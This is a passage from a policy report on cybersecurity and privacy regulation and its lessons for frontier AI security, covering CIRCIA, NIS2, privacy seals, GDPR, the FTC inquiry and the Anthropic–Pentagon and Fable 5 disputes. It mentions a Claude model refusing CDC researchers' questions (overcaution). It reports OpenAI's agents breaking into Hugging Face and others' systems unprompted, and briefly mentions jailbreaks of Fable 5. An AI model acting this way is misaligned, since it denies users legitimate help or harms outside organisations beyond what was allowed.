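The requirements still have a weak legal footing. TSA has had to renew them each year, according to a notice from DHS, its parent department. TSA proposed permanent rules for pipelines and railways in November 2024 (TSA, 2024), but it was still using the temporary ones in January 2026.

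#### Reporting attacks

Congress went further in 2022 with a law directing CISA to require companies in critical industries to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. With these reports, CISA could spot a campaign against several companies and warn others before the attackers reached them.

More than four years later, the requirement is not in force. CISA proposed a detailed rule in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Companies objected that it would cover too many of them, cost too much and duplicate other reports. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and the White House was still reviewing it on 11 November, as MeriTalk's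 *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House* (2026) reported. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) forecasts that it will take effect in early 2027.

#### The 2023 strategy

In March 2023 the Biden administration abandoned the 2003 position. Its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* said that voluntary measures had brought improvements, but that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to inadequate and inconsistent results. It called for minimum requirements in critical industries and a law making software companies liable for neglecting security. Congress had not passed such a law when Biden left office. In February 2026 Trump administration officials announced that a new national strategy was coming, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Expects Final CIRCIA Rule in September* (2026).

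### The European approach

The European Union has chosen broad requirements instead of separate rules for each industry. The NIS2 directive, adopted in 2022, covers organisations that provide important services. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers companies that make or sell digital products.

| | NIS2 directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | Makers, importers and sellers of hardware and software |
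| Main duty | Manage security risks, including those from suppliers, with senior managers held responsible | Design products securely and fix weaknesses, usually for at least five years |
| First report | Within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in the product |
| Highest fine | €10 million or 2% of worldwide sales, whichever is more | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide sales, whichever is more |
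| Start date | National laws due by 17 October 2024 | Reporting from 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to the principle that the 2023 American strategy endorsed, since it puts responsibility on the makers of insecure products and not only on the customers who suffer from them. Makers are usually better placed than customers to fix a weakness, and one repair can protect all of them.

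Even with a law in place, Europe's approach was slow and uneven. NIS2 takes effect through national legislation, and most member states missed the deadline. In May 2025 the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of the 27. A company that operates across Europe could therefore find the rules in place in some countries but not others. Countries had also applied NIS2's predecessor, a 2016 directive, very differently.

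### Effects on breaches and spending

The European Commission's impact assessment for NIS2 forecast that newly covered companies would raise their spending on computer security by up to 22% in the first years, and companies already under the 2016 directive by up to 12%. A good deal of any increase could go to paperwork.

There is much less evidence about breaches. The figures for chemical plants, pipelines and cloud services count inspections, approved plans and authorisations. They show that governments can get companies to do things they were not doing before, but not how much harm this prevented. Researchers have measured effects on victims more directly for laws that require companies to tell people when their personal data is stolen.

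The effect of public intervention on cybersecurity is hard to measure. Companies often keep attacks quiet, so a new reporting requirement can make the number of known attacks rise even as security improves. Governments also tend to act after a disaster, when frightened companies would probably have spent more anyway. The attack on Colonial Pipeline, for example, had already shown its competitors that criminals could shut a pipeline before TSA stepped in.

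The inspections that produced data on chemical plants ended with the programme, so researchers cannot use them to compare the same plants with and without regulation. The 2022 reporting law could help more, because CISA would receive comparable reports from many industries. But CISA would have few reports from before the requirement, so the data would be more useful for comparing industries and tracking later changes than for judging the rules that already exist.

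### What carries over to frontier AI

All three of RAND's reasons for public intervention apply to AI developers. A thief needs to rob only the least secure developer, a stolen model could harm people who have no connection with the company, and government agencies want to use the models with secret data. Because the losses could fall on outsiders, AI developers are more like chemical plants than payment card companies, which wrote strict rules to protect their own money. AI developers could write similar rules through an industry group, but they would have less reason to make them strict enough to protect everyone else.

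The record also supports outside inspection. Contractors overestimated or overstated their own compliance, and chemical inspectors regularly found gaps at sites whose operators knew they were high-risk. AI developers have more security expertise than most chemical plant operators, so inspectors might find fewer simple mistakes. But even expert developers still need outside checks. Hugging Face noticed OpenAI's agents before OpenAI understood what the agents were doing.

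None of these cases shows that requirements can stop a leading state. Criminals carried out the attack on Colonial Pipeline, and state hackers got into Microsoft products that federal agencies used. Requirements like those for pipelines could plausibly help developers reach SL3, which is aimed at criminals and insiders. The argument for SL4 and SL5 has to rest on other grounds, such as the intelligence and secure sites that only governments can provide.

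Unlike these industries, frontier AI has very few companies, which should make oversight easier. TSA could resolve misunderstandings with 100 pipeline operators one at a time, which CISA could never do with 316,000 organisations. Mitch and colleagues also expect that a small number of developers would allow more tailored rules. But a small industry leaves the government with fewer alternatives. FedRAMP approved GCC High partly because agencies already depended on it, and a regulator could find it just as hard to reject a model that the armed forces and half the civil service used every day.

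Speed is a greater problem. The government left its chemical guidance unchanged for over a decade and has spent more than four years on the reporting rule. In those four years, AI developers have replaced their best models many times. The pipeline requirements are a more useful example. TSA issued them quickly because it already had emergency powers, and it has revised them regularly. Annual renewal gives companies less certainty, but it forces officials to reconsider the rules.

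Waiting for a disaster would also do more harm in AI than it did in these industries, whose rules came after the blackouts, the card thefts and the Colonial attack. Electricity companies can restore power and banks can issue new cards, but a developer cannot retrieve stolen copies of its model weights. Mitch and colleagues note that AI has little history of security failures that seriously harmed society, so policymakers have to decide with less evidence than the regulators of those industries had.

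Existing standards also need some adaptation. The Foundation for American Innovation has surveyed widely used standards, including the NIST framework, to find which of their assumptions fail in data centres that train frontier models. EU laws are also an imperfect fit for frontier AI. NIS2 covers cloud providers and data centres but does not list AI developers as a separate sector, and the Cyber Resilience Act mostly excludes stand-alone online services, through which most customers use frontier models.

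The least familiar problem is a product that can attack other people by itself. Older security measures such as separate networks, limited access and constant monitoring can help contain an AI agent as well as keep out hackers. Reporting rules are less suitable because they generally put the duty on the organisation that suffers an attack. Under the proposed US rule, Hugging Face would have had to report the break-in at its company, if the rule covered it. OpenAI might have had to report the damage to its own systems, but not necessarily what its agents had done to anyone else's. A reporting rule for frontier AI would also have to cover the harm a developer's models cause to others.

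## What public intervention achieved in data privacy

In the late 1990s the US government let websites write their own rules for handling personal data, and the FTC repeatedly checked how well this worked. Laws on stolen personal data, medical records and, in Europe, personal data in general came at the same time or later. Researchers have measured how some of these laws affected victims and companies, something they have rarely managed to do for security rules in other industries.

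### Websites that wrote their own rules

In June 1998 the FTC published a survey of more than 1,400 websites. In a general sample of 674 US commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% gave any notice of what they did with it. The agency asked Congress for a law to protect children's data and gave the rest of the industry more time. Congress passed the children's law that year.

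The FTC judged websites by four practices. A site should tell visitors how it uses their data (notice), let them refuse further uses (choice), let them see and correct their records (access), and protect the data (security). In 1999 a Georgetown University survey of busy sites found that only 10% had privacy statements that touched on all four. In *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), a majority of the FTC's commissioners still recommended patience.

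The agency surveyed busy sites itself in early 2000 and reported the results in the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000).

| Finding in 2000 | Random sample of 335 busy sites | 91 of the 100 busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Collected personal identifying information | 97% | 99% |
| Posted at least one statement about privacy | 88% | 100% |
| Met the basic standards for notice and choice | 41% | 60% |
| Followed all four practices at least in part | 20% | 42% |
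| Displayed a privacy seal from an outside certifier | 8% | 45% |

Companies had responded to the pressure, but mostly by posting a statement, which was the easiest step. The rise from 14% to 88% exaggerates their progress, because only the 2000 sample was drawn from busy sites. Both surveys counted what websites promised, so they could not show whether the sites kept their promises.

The industry had a commercial reason to protect privacy better. One study cited by the FTC estimated that worries about privacy had cost online shops as much as $2.8 billion in 1999, when their total sales were between $20 billion and $33 billion. But a single careful shop could not make people trust online shopping, and a careless shop would benefit from any trust that others built. AI developers face a similar problem if one company's security failure makes customers distrust all of them.

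In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to issue the report and ask Congress for a law requiring the four practices in general terms. An agency would have set the details, and industry programmes would have kept a role. Congress did not pass such a law. Timothy Muris, who became FTC chairman in 2001, decided to enforce existing laws more vigorously before asking for new ones. Supporters of self-regulation could fairly say that two years was a short trial and that the figures were improving. The FTC's majority thought some companies would never adopt the leading companies' standards unless a law required it.

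### The seal that attracted the wrong websites

Privacy seals were the industry's main way of enforcing its own rules. A website paid a certifier such as TRUSTe, which let the site display a logo if it met the certifier's standards.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether visitors could rely on the TRUSTe logo. Edelman compared TRUSTe's membership list with ratings of about half a million popular websites by SiteAdvisor, a company that inspected sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed them on separate virtual computers, and scanned for spyware.

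| | With a TRUSTe seal | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share that were untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

which means that good sites must be more likely than bad ones to have it. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures would have become more suspicious on seeing the logo.

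A famous, honest website gains little from a seal, while a dishonest one can use it to attract people who would otherwise stay away. Economists call this adverse selection. The seal was also easy to get and keep. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and charged up to $7,999 a year, which it could not collect from a site it rejected. It had withdrawn only two seals in ten years, and had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 without requiring any member to change its practices.

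Visitors may have kept trusting the logo because the first members deserved it. Reputable companies had set up TRUSTe, partly to avoid regulation by the FTC. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4% of members were by January 2006. This trend is less certain than the main result, because Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour over the years.

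TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that it turned down 12% of applicants on average and that every site it certified had needed to change something first. The seal and the ratings also measured different things. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules, while SiteAdvisor would mark it down. But people who saw a logo about trust probably also expected it to rule out spyware. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. The difference remained when he accounted for sites' popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

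A rival certifier, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more carefully. Only 3 of its 287 members in the data (about 1%) were untrustworthy. The sample is too small to prove its seal was better, and the estimate for more complex sites suggested it was worse. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones. A strict certifier can struggle to survive if websites can choose a lenient one or none at all, and private AI auditors face the same risk.

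Outside investigators sometimes found what a certifier had missed. In 2004 the privacy certifier TRUSTe investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later sued and found that Gratis had sold 7.2 million users' details despite promising not to.

### Laws on stolen personal data

The states acted where Congress had not. California passed a law in 2002 that requires businesses and state agencies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. A company has to follow the law of the state where each victim lives, so an Oregon shop that loses Californians' data must notify them under California's law. One large state could therefore change how companies behaved across the country. By the end of 2009, 45 states had passed such laws, and the rest eventually did too.

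Breach notification laws can reduce harm by warning people, who can then close an account or freeze their credit record before a thief uses the data. Companies may also spend more on security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending the warnings. Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, describes this second effect as reducing an externality, because the company bears more of the cost of a breach.

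Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, counted identity thefts rather than breaches because reporting laws also bring more breaches to light. They used victims' complaints to the FTC from every state between 2002 and 2009, grouped into six-month periods. States had adopted their laws at different times, so they could compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not, while accounting for permanent differences between states and for national trends.

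Romanosky and colleagues estimated that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Company breaches accounted for at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the laws would have reduced all identity theft by only about 2%. Identity theft cost Americans and their companies about $56 billion in 2005, so even a 2% reduction in losses would save more than $1 billion a year. The 6.1% estimate depends on victims reporting the crime, and many do not. Romanosky and colleagues also cite a survey in which 56% of victims did not know how the thief got their data.

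A later study casts doubt on the idea that customers punish careless companies. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, the largest US home improvement chain. The company apparently learned of the theft from an independent journalist, months after it began. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, the main competitor, within three miles with 114 that did not, reasoning that angry customers could easily switch if a Lowe's was nearby. Over the 20 weeks around the disclosure, the stores near a Lowe's did no worse than the others.

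The result for sales was imprecise, and the data are consistent with a fall of well over 10%. The result for visits was more precise and is consistent with a drop of at most about 5%. The study covered debit cards from one bank, and its comparison would miss any customers who abandoned both groups of stores equally. Research on other companies has found some losses after a breach, such as a brief 0.6% fall in share price, but they tended to fade.

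The two studies are compatible if the laws work mainly by helping victims protect themselves. The average may also hide large differences between states. Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that some laws also require companies to tell regulators, some let victims sue, and some apply only when harm seems likely. When Romanosky and colleagues compared the laws, the maximum fine was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida.

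States later passed laws that covered more than stolen data. In 2018, California passed a general privacy law that lets people see the data a company holds about them, ask the company to delete it, and stop the company from selling it. More than a dozen other states followed. Americans got some of the rights that the FTC had requested in 2000, but their rights depend on which state they live in.

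### Health records and a shortage of investigators

In health care, Congress did pass a privacy law, but it provides little money to enforce it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) and its regulations require hospitals, insurers and other organisations to protect patients' records. Mitch and colleagues count more than a million organisations under these rules. The Office for Civil Rights, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces them.

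| | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 130 | 91 |
| Complaints received | 11,426 | 46,401 |
| Complaints per investigator | 88 | 510 |

The number of investigators fell by 30% over this period, to a low of 60 in 2022. These figures come from a letter in which the office explained why it needed more money, and the complaints include civil rights cases as well as privacy ones. The office also wrote that large data breaches rose from 2 to 721, which is misleading because the starting figure is so low. HIPAA Journal counts around 200 large breaches in 2010 and 2011, and 745 in 2023, which is a clear but much smaller increase.

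The HHS inspector general's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* found that the office had audited 207 organisations in 2016 and 2017 and then stopped for lack of money. The office's auditors checked at most 8 of 180 requirements, and none of the 8 concerned physical or technical protections, such as locks on server rooms or controls on who can open a file. They found serious problems at more than 70 organisations, but the office opened only three follow-up reviews.

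The office replied that audits were voluntary and that an organisation could choose to pay a fine instead of fixing a problem. HHS OIG disagreed, because an organisation that has paid a fine still has to obey the rules. The two still could not agree on this more than twenty years after the security rules were written. The office has asked Congress for the power to seek court orders, which would settle such cases.

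The rise in breaches does not prove that HIPAA failed. Hospitals moved from paper to computers over the same years, and criminals became better at attacking them. Without the law there might have been more breaches, and fewer would have become public. The figures are much better evidence that enforcement was weak. An organisation with poor security had little reason to expect an audit, and even a bad result rarely had consequences.

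### What Europe's general privacy law changed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to report most breaches to a regulator within 72 hours. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules up to €20 million or 4% of annual worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

The GDPR, the EU's data privacy law, led companies to store and process less data. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández, Li and Peng (2024) compared European and American customers of a large cloud provider. Two years after the law took effect, European companies stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less computing. Storing less data probably protected people by leaving less for thieves to take, but the law also made data more expensive to use.

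Some smaller businesses disappeared. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new ones then fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that investment in young European technology companies also fell relative to investment in American ones. These studies measured lost business but not the value of better privacy, so they cannot show whether Europeans were worse off overall.

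The GDPR also helped the largest companies, at least for a while. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside firms that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these firms. They tended to drop the smaller ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted longer in advertising.

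In a 2022 review of the economic research, Johnson found that most studies showed harm to companies, while benefits to consumers were harder to measure. Johnson also warned that good comparisons are scarce because many companies outside Europe changed their practices too.

Enforcement against the largest companies has been slow. Ireland's regulator handles many of their cases because their European headquarters are there. In May 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion, a record at the time, for sending Europeans' data to the United States without enough protection from American surveillance. The dispute began with a 2013 complaint. A large maximum fine may influence a company's plans as soon as a law takes effect, but the company has less reason to comply quickly if it expects a dispute to last ten years.

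### How the FTC built its own privacy rules

The FTC had no general privacy law to enforce, so it used its long-standing power under the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most of the economy. The agency told Congress in 1999 that this included business on the internet.

A company that breaks its published privacy policy has deceived its customers, so the FTC can act even if no law required the policy. The websites that posted statements under pressure in the late 1990s therefore gave the agency something to enforce. The FTC can also act against unfair practices when no promise was broken. It has to show that the practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury. The agency has used this test against companies with careless security. In 2015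 a federal appeals court upheld that approach in a case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose computers had been hacked three times.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it obtains an order governing the company's conduct, often for twenty years, and can seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

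State governments often join these cases. In July 2026 the FTC, Utah and California sued Hims and Hers, which provides medical care online. They allege that it shared patients' health information with Meta, Snap and others despite assuring patients of their privacy. Five more states joined in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026).

The FTC's power over unfair or deceptive practices does not let it make any rule it thinks wise. In August 2026 the agency acknowledged that Congress had not authorised it to ban personalised prices, which companies set using data about each customer. It could act only against unfair or deceptive ones, as Arnold & Porter's *The FTC Ramps Up Its Pricing-Related Inquiries* (2026) explains. It would probably face a similar limit if it tried to require every AI developer to meet a particular security level.

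### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC is now using the same power on frontier AI developers. It disclosed its investigation on 30 September 2026, a day after the companies signed the voluntary White House accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September | The FTC discloses an inquiry into the AI industry, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the evaluator METR |
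| 14 October | It sends Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long |
| 26 October | It demands testimony from Anthropic executives and says people at other AI companies have received similar demands |

The FTC wants documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, which it could use to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors of significant costs and possible changes to the design of its models. The inquiry may affect the company's behaviour even if it never leads to a case. As of 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company, according to *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (Infobae, 2026).

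The FTC can demand documents from a company and go to court if it refuses. This is a large advantage over voluntary cooperation, which let OpenAI limit what outside researchers saw of the Hugging Face attack. However, the FTC normally keeps such documents confidential during an investigation, so the public and other developers may learn little from them until a case begins.

The FTC will still have to fit the incidents into consumer protection law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test that ends in a hack, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Infobae reports that Ferguson also said the records showed systems following their instructions, not acting on their own. In the published account of the Hugging Face attack, however,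 nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack the company. A developer could be careless in either case, but it would be easier to blame if its instructions had caused the attack.

A deception claim is also an awkward way to protect people who never dealt with the developer. OpenAI had made no promise to many of the organisations whose systems its agents entered. The FTC could argue that the tests were unfair, but it would then have to prove substantial injury to consumers.

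### Governments that collect data themselves

Governments are among the largest collectors of personal data, so they don't always want the privacy rules that would be best for the public. Police may want companies to keep records that customers want deleted. The Meta fine is an example of this conflict, since European regulators were trying to protect people from US government surveillance.

Public bodies also lose data. Hydari and colleagues describe how, around 2022, California's justice department exposed the names, ages and addresses of people who had applied over a ten-year period for permits to carry concealed guns. The state had by then been a leader in privacy law for two decades. Its 2002 law rightly covered state agencies as well as companies. A law on AI security could also cover agencies that hold copies of frontier models or use them with secret data.

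The government has a stronger interest in frontier AI than in most personal data, because a model that can break into computers is useful to spies and soldiers. An agency that wants to use such a model has good reason to protect it from foreign thieves, but less reason to tell the public what it can do.

### What carries over to frontier AI

The FTC's history is some evidence that voluntary promises can work, as long as companies publish them and an agency can enforce them. But a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The law the FTC proposed in 2000 would have prevented this by setting a minimum that every website had to meet.

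Disclosure seems to work best when it reaches someone who can act on it. A person who hears about a stolen card number can cancel the card, but an ordinary ChatGPT user can do very little about stolen model weights. Other developers could look for the same intruder, and hospitals could quickly fix the weaknesses that the stolen model is good at finding. A notification rule for frontier AI should therefore put these developers and hospitals ahead of the general public. The Home Depot study found that customers kept shopping there even though their own card numbers were at risk, which gives reason to doubt that customers would punish a developer after a theft.

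Compliance costs could favour large AI companies, as they did in Europe. The danger is smaller for rules that cover only frontier models, since anyone who can afford to train one can probably afford a security audit. It would grow if lawmakers extended the rules to small companies that adapt existing models. The loss of so many apps after the GDPR suggests lawmakers should be careful about where they set the threshold.

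The Office for Civil Rights had 91 investigators, far too few for a million health care organisations. The same number would be a large team for half a dozen frontier developers, but the investigators' knowledge would matter more than their number. An inspector who checked 8 of 180 requirements at a frontier developer, and none of the technical ones, would miss most of the measures that protect the model weights.

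The biggest weakness in comparing data privacy with frontier AI security is that the harms differ. Privacy losses usually harm many people a little, often building up over years. A regulator can learn from thousands of breaches, as Romanosky and colleagues did, and tighten the rules if they don't work. A stolen frontier model could help someone attack a power grid within days, and there may never be enough thefts to compare one set of rules with another.

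Privacy enforcement also mostly happens after the damage is done. A $5 billion penalty can make a company more careful with its users' data in future, but if a developer loses its best model, the same penalty would protect only models it builds later.

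## Whether governments can be trusted with power over frontier models

The case for public involvement assumes that officials would use their power to make frontier AI more secure. But they might not know how, might use the power to punish critics, or might end up serving the companies they oversee. In 2026 the US government gave some reason for each of these worries. Most of the evidence comes from one administration and its dealings with one company, Anthropic, so it can show how these problems arise but is weaker evidence of how common they are.

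### Expertise in government

A handful of companies held most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 study by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Government laboratories led the development of nuclear technology, and a military research agency paid for the work behind the early internet, so officials understood both from the start. But private companies developed modern AI, and the private sector owned almost 94% of US computing power.

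Egan and colleagues wanted the government to put CAISI in charge of AI risks across all federal agencies and give it enough money for the job. They did not think the government should leave security to the companies, which lacked national security expertise and had little commercial reason to manage risks to the country. They expected companies to share less as the disadvantages of openness grew, and wanted officials to have a plan ready for compulsory testing.

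A year later CAISI, now called CAISSI, still has only $10 million a year. Egan and colleagues cited forecasts that Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, but most of that money goes into data centres, which a testing body does not need to match. The British institute is a fairer comparison, and matching its budget would cost the United States only about $70 million more a year.

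Experienced staff are harder to replace than funding. AP reports that the centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and that the next director resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has been acting director since then, and other staff have also left.

The government also has a poor record of protecting its own secrets. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check data on 21.5 million people. The data included the fingerprints of 5.6 million people, who cannot change them. AI researchers would have to hand over the same kind of personal information if the government vetted them.

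The NSA lost something closer to a frontier model, a tool it had used to break into Windows computers, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. A month later attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. In June it helped spread NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that also crippled companies elsewhere. Microsoft had released a fix before the leak, but many organisations had not installed it.

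These failures show that an agency can be excellent at stealing other people's secrets and still lose its own, which matters because the NSA's expertise is one of the main arguments for involving the government in SL5. They don't show that companies would have done better. Every agency that holds a copy of a model gives thieves another target, as every additional developer does. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the copies of its models that the Pentagon uses. The Pentagon and its contractors therefore have to protect them.

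### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human control. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

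On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

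More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation. He wrote that the military needed "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. He also told everyone who did business with the military to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

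The law did not let Hegseth impose that wider boycott. Before using the label at all, he had to consult the relevant officials, find in writing that no milder measure would work, and notify Congress. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo dated three days after the announcement. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, called Anthropic a hostile company. Two days later he emailed the company's chief executive that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

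Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. The courts considered largely the same facts but reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the law covers | An "adversary" who might sabotage a system | "Any person" who might do so |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, the Pentagon had no real evidence that it would sabotage its models | Yes, because the way it trained Claude could hamper operations, even without hostile intent |
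| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Steps the Pentagon skipped | Unlawful and harmful to Anthropic | A harmless error |

The appeals court split 2–1. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority resolved unclear points of law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority relied partly on an incident in which Claude had refused to answer questions from government researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The California court had found that the researchers were using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought that the second law also required malicious intent. Anthropic has asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear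 the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that they would probably agree to rehear it.

The Pentagon had a serious argument that soldiers could die if a model refused to help during an operation, and that voters did not elect Anthropic to decide how the military fights. That is a good reason to buy from another company, which the California court agreed the Pentagon was free to do. But it does not justify telling an army boot supplier to stop using Claude in its accounting department.

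The dispute was about how the government used a model, but it could also affect how well developers protect their models. If officials can call a developer a threat because of an argument over a contract, its staff may hesitate to tell those officials about a weakness in its security.

### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave vetted security teams Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards against hacking. On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, the company received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether inside the United States or abroad. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone. Simon Willison, a software developer whose script checked Fable about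 once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, as he recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026).

Accounts of the reason differ. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method amounted to asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. It also said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) relays a report that an unnamed company had told the government about the jailbreak.

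The Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the models' safeguards. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, would not confirm or deny this at a hearing in July, according to S&P Global (2026). He told Congress that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

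The government may have been right to worry. The Next Web reports that the UK AI Security Institute had developed a partial jailbreak of Fable 5 for questions about software weaknesses in only a few hours. A quick pause could have prevented harm if criminals were about to learn a better method. But testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a jailbreak that defeated them broadly. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from security teams using it to defend their systems.

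#### A law written for something else

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes this way of applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but its restrictions covered people from every foreign country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

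Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce had this power. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Commerce's best reply would probably be that foreign companies can use the answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. But its rules generally don't treat giving someone a finished program as releasing the source code, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out the code from the program.

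The missing procedure is a bigger problem than the awkward legal fit, because Congress could easily write a better law and officials could still use it arbitrarily. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Commerce twelve questions (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). They asked, among other things:

- what standard Commerce had applied, and whether it had tested other companies' models against it
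- whether it had shown Anthropic the evidence and given it a chance to fix the problem first
- who could restore access, and on what criteria
- whether it had followed the law on consulting other agencies and the public

At the hearing, Kessler confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and argued that the law did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. An official could therefore shut down a globally used model with less review than a shipment of sensitive equipment might receive.

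#### How the restriction ended

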